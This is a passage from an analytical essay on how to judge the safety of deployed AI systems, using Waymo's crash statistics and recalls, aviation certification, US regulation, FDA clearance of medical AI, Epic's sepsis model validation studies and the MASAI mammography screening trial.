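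Given this objection, there should be no general presumption against predicting what individuals will do. A system will sometimes predict better than the person it replaces, and its developer should be free to prove that. But the system should also be compared with alternatives other than the current judge or recruiter. Wang and colleagues note that a simple points formula, which a clerk can work out by hand, often predicts as well as machine learning and is much easier to challenge. Where nobody can predict success well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

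The objection barely weakens the case for notice, explanation and appeal. People rejected by a biased official need these protections too, so human bias is a reason to extend them. Their main weakness is that they make decisions less efficient, and Narayanan admits that the best balance between efficiency and procedural protection is unclear. An appeals process run cheaply may also be worthless. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula.

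Bans have a different drawback because they also rule out good uses. Banning a system that cannot work does little harm, but banning live face recognition could delay the rescue of an abducted child. The European Union tries to keep that benefit through exceptions, but police can use them only if the cameras, software and watchlists are already in place, and a later government could use the same equipment against protesters. Supporters of a complete ban have to argue that preventing this misuse justifies letting some rescues come too late.

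## Transport and whether a good crash record shows safety

Few people would want to ban driverless cars that drove well enough, so the debate is mostly about evidence. Waymo says its crash record shows that its cars already make roads safer where they operate. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, went further in the *New York Times* in December 2025, comparing the record to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold.

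Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, rejects a low average crash rate as a sufficient test of safety. He has also long argued that self-driving cars have driven too few miles to show anything about deaths. Waymo's position is somewhat similar. The company writes that its crash comparison is not meant to establish what is safe enough, and that it decides this before each release with a safety case.

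### How Waymo compares its cars with people

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious if anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, dies or suffers an incapacitating injury, regardless of who was at fault.

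The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the places where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark ranges from 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco.

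A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so it must compare its rate with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers. The average crash in police records involves about 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

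NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to police, whereas robotaxi companies must report all of theirs. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rate for crashes with any injury upward, to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67, which is 82 percent lower. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74 percent lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious crashes, an omission that if anything favours the human drivers.

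Some differences between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark remain. Crash rates rise late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxis or with sober drivers, but nobody publishes the mileage data needed.

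A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the point about old cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars evidently explain little of the gap. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on whether somebody called the police.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

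Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 percent. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If the cars were really as dangerous as the average driver, and crashes happened independently, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be:

e⁻⁵⁸ × (1 + 58 + 58²/2 + 58³/6) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹

Luck cannot explain the result. Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human rate more than sixfold, and none of the known gaps in the data would cause an error close to that large.

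Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The smaller improvement makes sense, since careful driving can do little to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

Peer reviewers have examined the method in several papers, including one that covers 56.7 million miles and breaks the results down by crash type. Waymo employees wrote most of this research, and the later totals on its website have not been peer reviewed, but anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who thinks the agreement between cities strengthens the conclusions. Quartz summarises the critics' objections: the cars drive only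 on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, there have been few severe crashes, and too much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners.

The last objection is a good reason to fund independent work, but it does not account for a twentyfold difference. On surface streets in these five areas, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers are.

### Why deaths take so many miles

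Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, and a fleet may go a long way without one by luck. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is e⁻ʳᵐ. Statisticians usually want that chance below 5 percent before they conclude that the fleet's rate is lower than *r*. This requires *rm* to be about 3, so:

miles needed with no deaths ≈ 3 ÷ human death rate per mile

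Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With the death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. The national rate was about 1.2 in 2024, which gives 250 million. The same formula works for other outcomes, and Waymo's fleet drives a little over 4 million miles a week:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
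|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | More than a year |

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped, and another driver then struck and killed him. Neither death seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the fatal crash rate for human drivers also counts crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two.

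With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the required distance rises to 525 million miles. If nobody else dies in a crash with a Waymo, the fleet should reach that distance in the autumn of 2027. One more death would delay this by several months.

The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles involved. Waymo advises against using it and does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a local comparison.

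There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. The software does not drink or text, and it is designed to keep to the speed limit. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence and the serious-injury figures make a reduction in deaths likely, but the miles driven so far have not yet shown one on their own.

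### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars mostly did so until a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

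According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company recorded the first illegal pass of a school bus on 22 September, updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

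NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier fix worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo finished the update. Austin's school district alone documented at least 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

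Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. But police see only some violations, and we can't conclude much from the lack of citations without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered.

### Closed freeway lanes

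Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

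Waymo left the freeways, changed its software and began to return on 25 June, with public rides following in late July. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The company issued another update on 6 November, and Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) instead reports that three cars drove into coned-off lanes on Route 101 on 5 November. If these were the same three cars, it is unclear whether the 6 November update failed or came a day too late to stop them.

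California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars from freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The department also pointed to a Waymo that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving in every state.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. When Waymo announced that recall, it was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The other concerns hand signals at intersections and followed a collision in which a car had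 obeyed a police officer's directions until something blocked the officer from view.

### How both records can be true

Neither problem shows up in Waymo's crash figures, because the company leaves freeways out of the comparison and illegally passing a school bus counts only if it results in a crash.

A dangerous fault can cause too few injuries to be noticeable in a fleet's crash total. Suppose the fleet illegally passes 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 1,000 seriously injures a child. That adds one serious injury every ten years. Human drivers covering the fleet's present mileage would have more than 400 serious crashes in the same period. An analyst could not detect the school-bus fault in totals of that size. Parents can still reasonably object to the risk, because it is avoidable and falls entirely on children.

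Waymo might argue, with some justification, that human drivers are worse. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. But a software fault can affect the whole fleet at once, and seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day.

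This also limits the statistics, because the calculation for the 58 expected crashes treats each crash as an independent event. That is reasonable for the miles already driven, but a shared fault could cause several crashes in one night, and the interval of 85 to 99 percent does not allow for that. The future rate is more uncertain than this interval, which describes only the past rate.

A crash record is also a poor guide to whether a car took proper care in a particular case. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Waymo may be right about the braking, but a careful driver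 might also have been going more slowly to begin with, since it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

### What an update does to old evidence

The school-bus fault shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. Waymo's cars had driven more than 70 million miles without a driver before August 2025, but the fault did not exist yet, so those miles could not have revealed it. Old crashes can also make the cars look less safe than they are, because engineers may have fixed the causes years ago.

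Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are fair. Its last two sets of figures allow a rough check on recent performance. They imply 50 expected serious crashes and 3 actual ones up to March 2026, and 58 expected and 3 actual up to June. Expected crashes therefore rose by about eight while actual crashes apparently didn't rise at all. If Waymo's true crash rate matched the expected rate, this would happen by luck about once in 3,000 times. The count of actual crashes for this period could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

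The mileage requirements in the table limit what a crash record can prove about a single release. The whole fleet needs three or four weeks without a serious crash to show that a release beats human drivers on serious injuries. Showing the same for deaths takes more than a year. The releases that introduced and removed the school-bus fault were 11 weeks apart, so a record on deaths will always cover several versions of the software. Judging whether next month's release is safe therefore has to rely on tests made before it goes out, and on an argument that the changes have not broken anything that used to work.

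The formula also gives the amount of testing needed to verify a repair. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars now wrongly pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. Collecting that many encounters with closed freeway lanes could take years on real roads, so much of the evidence has to come from test tracks and simulation. A simulated work zone helps only if it includes the awkward features of real ones, such as a gap between cones wide enough for a car.

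### Tesla's thinner record

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Those early miles are weak evidence of how safe the car is without an employee, because nobody knows how many crashes the employees prevented by intervening.

Tesla has also disclosed less than Waymo. Through early 2026 it asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, and its published safety statistics mostly concerned owners' cars with a driver supervising. Those owners drive many miles on freeways, where crashes are rarer, so the figures are not comparable with Waymo's.

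Waymo's crash record does not show that Tesla's cars are safe, because Tesla's cars have different software and rely on cameras without lidar. A new company's cars have to drive about 14 million miles with nobody on board to intervene, and without a serious crash, before the mileage alone shows that they are safer than human drivers. Until then, a regulator can learn very little from the company's crash record alone, even though its cars are most likely to have undiscovered faults during this period.

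### How aviation certifies software

Demonstrating aviation's one-in-a-billion target by flying would take, by the formula, 3 billion hours without a failure that destroys the aircraft, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators instead require manufacturers to show how they designed and checked the system before an airliner carries passengers. For the most critical software, the usual standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test every condition that affects a decision.

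A neural network does not fit this method, because nobody can trace the millions of numbers set during its training to written requirements. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm and building up experience from there. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Engineers can test a fixed system and each new version of it, but a system that learns in flight may change after they test it.

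In a few cases, mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than testing. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) examined experimental neural networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. They proved, for instance, that under certain conditions a network would never give particular wrong advice, and they found a case in which one network broke a rule. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A robotaxi's cameras produce millions of numbers several times a second, so no similar proof is yet possible for the whole task of driving.

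Aviation's approach can fail too. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX with flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, the agency estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Compared with that decision, California's freeway ban looks reasonable. After one repair failed, the department took the cars out of the conditions in which they were failing, before anyone was hurt.

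### What the law requires

No federal rule requires a company to show that its driving software is safe before using it on public roads. A 2021 NHTSA order, since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Outsiders can check Waymo's figures only because of this order. Some federal vehicle standards still assume that a vehicle has human controls. A company that wants to leave those controls out can apply for an exemption, which has traditionally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

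The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case for automated vehicles and would raise the exemption limit to 90,000. As introduced, it would not require NHTSA to approve the safety case before the cars went into use. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would require companies to define the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and to operate them only in those conditions.

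The states decide who may operate self-driving cars. California has separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission must also approve paid rides. The DMV can restrict a permit when it sees a danger. In 2025 it proposed requiring a safety case and a minimum number of test miles for each stage. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

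Texas had no permit system until 2026. It now requires state authorisation, but grants it largely on the basis of the company's own statements, for example that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the software fails. Arizona also relies mainly on such statements. The same Waymo software release may therefore have to satisfy an official in San Francisco but face little official review in Phoenix.

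Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses a stricter comparison, requiring safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, whose crashes are included in Waymo's benchmark.

### What a standard for driverless cars would contain

A usable standard would require two kinds of evidence, because neither can replace the other. One is the crash rate on each type of road, compared with that of human drivers there. Waymo has supplied this comparison for surface streets but not for freeways. A good record at 30 miles an hour is weak evidence of safety at 65.

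The other is performance in named situations where a mistake could kill someone, such as school buses, work zones, emergency scenes and flooded roads. (Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).) The company would report how many times its cars had met each situation and how many times they had handled it wrongly, whether or not they hit anything. A regulator would set the limit, which could be stricter than the human rate where human drivers are known to behave badly, as they do around school buses.

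Each new release would go to a few cars first and would have to pass these tests again before it reached the whole fleet. Someone other than the company would choose some of the test scenarios and audit the mileage. If a repaired fault came back, the cars would stop driving in the part of their operational domain where it occurred until the company had shown, by meeting a number agreed in advance, that the new repair worked. California's order follows this pattern but gives no such number, so the public cannot judge whether the state has asked for too little.

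More data will settle some of the dispute. By late 2027, Waymo may have driven far enough to show whether fewer people die per mile than with human drivers. NHTSA's query should establish why the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the recall. If Waymo published records of its cars' encounters with school buses and work zones, outsiders could calculate whether its repairs had worked, without having to wait for a crash.

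We cannot use data to decide whether a car that is much safer than the average driver must also be as careful as a good driver in every situation that people care about. Slotkin's comparison with a medical trial is helpful. Doctors who stop a trial early because a drug saves lives still look for side effects, and they may withhold the drug from patients it harms. Waymo's record justifies keeping its cars on city streets, but the cars have failed repeatedly in work zones, which is reason enough to keep them off freeways until a repair has proved reliable.

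## Medicine and whether clearance before sale shows benefit to patients

Unlike a driverless car, a tool that reads medical scans generally needs a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. Many health researchers say that this clearance shows little about whether patients do better, though supporters of proof before deployment might expect the review to give medicine the best evidence of the four sectors.

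The FDA says that the products on its AI list have had "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The critics want more than this, because a scan-reading tool helps a patient with a bleed only if it detects the bleed in that hospital's scans, a radiologist opens the scan sooner because of the flag, and the earlier treatment makes a difference. The FDA's review mostly covers detection, and the test scans usually come from other hospitals.

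### How a device gets clearance

Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company names a "predicate", a similar product already legally on sale, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". This means the two have the same intended use and any differences in technology raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. The company has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as the predicate, but not that either one improves patients' health.

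A new kind of low- or moderate-risk product has no predicate, so it goes through a route called De Novo and can then serve as a predicate for later products. The riskiest products need premarket approval, which often requires clinical trials.

Software that warns of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, has followed this path. The FDA authorised its first sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo in 2024. It uses 22 measurements to estimate whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, according to MedTech Dive. Bayesian Health then applied to sell a tool that monitors a patient's whole health record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA (2026) cleared it on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application. AI CERTs' *FDA Greenlights Sepsis Deterioration Alerts Platform* names ImmunoScore as the predicate,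 so two products can evidently count as equivalent even if they use quite different data.

The FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and that its list is not exhaustive.

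The usual evidence for scan-reading software is a retrospective test, in which the company runs the software on stored scans and compares its answers with the diagnoses of expert radiologists. A prospective study follows new patients while the software is in use. The 510(k) route does not require one, and many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation, according to Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

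### Agreeing to updates in advance

Developers want to retrain their models after sale, and a fresh application for every update could take months. The FDA can therefore approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency's final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe in detail:

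- a list of specific changes the company expects to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how to reverse the update if it goes wrong;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A company could use a plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms, but not to make it predict a new condition. It could also adapt a tool that examines photographs of skin to accept pictures from more smartphone models, but could not change the tool's users from doctors to patients. If the company departs from the plan, it generally needs a new submission, and selling the altered device may be illegal.

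A company that names an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version from before the updates, unless the FDA has since cleared a newer one. Without this rule, a chain of equivalence claims could include versions that the agency never examined.

These plans are a sensible way to handle frequent software updates, a problem that road regulators also face with Waymo. But the FDA approves only the test, so patients encounter the new version before any official has seen how it performed.

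### Software that needs no clearance

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps professionals make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, its recommendations must go to a health professional, and that professional must be able to check the basis for them independently. The head-scan tool fails the first condition. A program that suggests a drug by applying published guidelines to a patient's record may meet all four.

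In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, it had treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that a company may now sell some such software without review. One example is software that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours, it would still need review, because a doctor in a hurry has less chance to check it. The FDA does not specify in the guidance where the line falls between these two cases.

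The FDA still considers some of this software to be regulated but chooses not to enforce the rules, so it could start enforcing them without a new law. A companion document lets companies skip review for wearables that estimate blood pressure, provided they sell them only for wellness and make no claims about disease. The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

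Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, think earlier oversight of low-risk software was sometimes too cautious, but they question whether the FDA has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. A badly validated risk score can mislead a doctor even if it predicts ten years ahead.

### What recalls reveal

The most cited evidence against the 510(k) route is about recalls. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls across 60 devices (6.3 percent of the total). Of those recalls, 79 came within a year of clearance, a share the researchers put at about double that for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

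These numbers are less alarming than they may sound. Although 43 percent of recalls came early, 96.6 percent of devices had no recall in their first year. Early recalls are also bound to be overrepresented among recently cleared devices, since a device cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to be recalled in its third year. Companies attributed 27 of the recalls to physical or biochemical hazards, and some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI. The link between recalls and missing validation could arise because companies that skip clinical tests are also less careful elsewhere. The Department of Health and Human Services said that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

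A low recall rate is also weak evidence that a device works. If a tool misses 15 percent of bleeds instead of the promised 5 percent, a hospital that never checks will not notice, and nobody will ask for a recall. The study is therefore better evidence that faults are found more often in untested products than it is of how well AI devices work in general. Optometry Times (2025) reports that Tinglong Dai, one of the study's authors, wants the FDA either to require human studies before approval or to "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". Expiring approvals seem better for moderate risks, because patients get the product sooner and the company still has a deadline for showing that it works.

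### The sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals switched on

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to hospitals, released a sepsis predictor in 2018 that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not yet authorised any sepsis tool, so the episode illustrates the risk of using such tools without review rather than a weakness in the review itself.

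At the University of Michigan's hospitals, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so:

cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843, or 33 percent

alerts that were right = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12 percent

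The model flagged 18 percent of patients and caught one in three sepsis cases. Flagging the same share of patients at random would have caught 18 percent of cases. Doctors had also spotted many of the patients the model caught. It identified only 183 people with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic had reported a much higher area under the curve (AUC), between about 0.77 and 0.83, than the 0.63 found at Michigan. The AUC, a common measure of such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he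 considered too imprecise to help a hospital or its patients.

A later test on 77,000 patients suggested another cause. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model looked accurate if researchers counted predictions it had made after patients received tests or treatment for sepsis. Doctors already suspected sepsis by then, so the predictions partly reflected their suspicions.

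Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It beat the old version in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and it remained fairly accurate when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But in August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original, despite the bad results published about it.

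### Why results differ between hospitals

The four health systems had adjusted the same model to their own records, and their results still differed considerably. Wong and colleagues set the alert in each system at the score that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
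| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common a condition is among the patients examined. Suppose a tool catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. In a hospital where 60 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 36 of them and 94 others, so 28 percent of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11 percent are correct. Nurses in the second hospital have more reason to ignore the alerts, even though the tool's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

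Sepsis was more common at Michigan than at MetroHealth, but the alerts at Michigan were right less often, so base rates do not explain Michigan's result. The model wrongly flagged about 17 percent of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4 percent at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that large teaching hospitals have sicker and more complicated patients, and that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis patients arrive with.

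The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one. If those patients are included as missed cases, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60 percent. A laboratory that returns blood counts faster could improve the system without any change to the model.

Results also depend on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.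 Many hospitals mute alerts for a while to reduce interruptions to staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one.

### Local validation and monitoring

A hospital can find out how a tool will perform by running it silently. The software scores real patients, but staff do not see the scores until analysts have compared them with what happened to those patients. The analysts choose an alert threshold, check the results for different groups of patients, and estimate how many alerts each shift would receive. Tufts, whose hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, was running Epic's model this way.

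Many hospitals skip this work. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about two thirds of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 61 percent of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. Small hospitals have fewer analysts and fewer cases. A hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to measure a detection rate of about 60 percent to within five percentage points. If it admits 1,000 patients a month and 3 percent develop sepsis, collecting that many cases takes about a year. By then the vendor may have released another version, so small hospitals need to pool their results.

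Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis, so a false alert can be counted as correct. Conversely, if early treatment stops a patient from meeting the definition of sepsis, a useful alert can look false. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests the first effect was small in their study. A hospital can reduce both problems by having doctors who have not seen the alerts review a sample of records.

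### Trials that follow patients

A randomised trial avoids much of this trouble because it compares similar patients treated with and without the AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports on the largest such trial in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, which followed almost 106,000 women. Half had ordinary Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

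The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the AI as no worse if the top of this range was below 1.20, which it narrowly was. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but a large increase is unlikely. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

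Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. The benefit to patients is less clear. The rates imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), while interval cancers, which appeared later, fell by only about 11 (from 93 to 82). Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced after the trial's two years, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

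MASAI is still far better evidence than a test on stored scans, because it measured the radiologists and the software working together. Its results may not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. A two-year trial also cannot rule out slower effects, such as radiologists losing skill.

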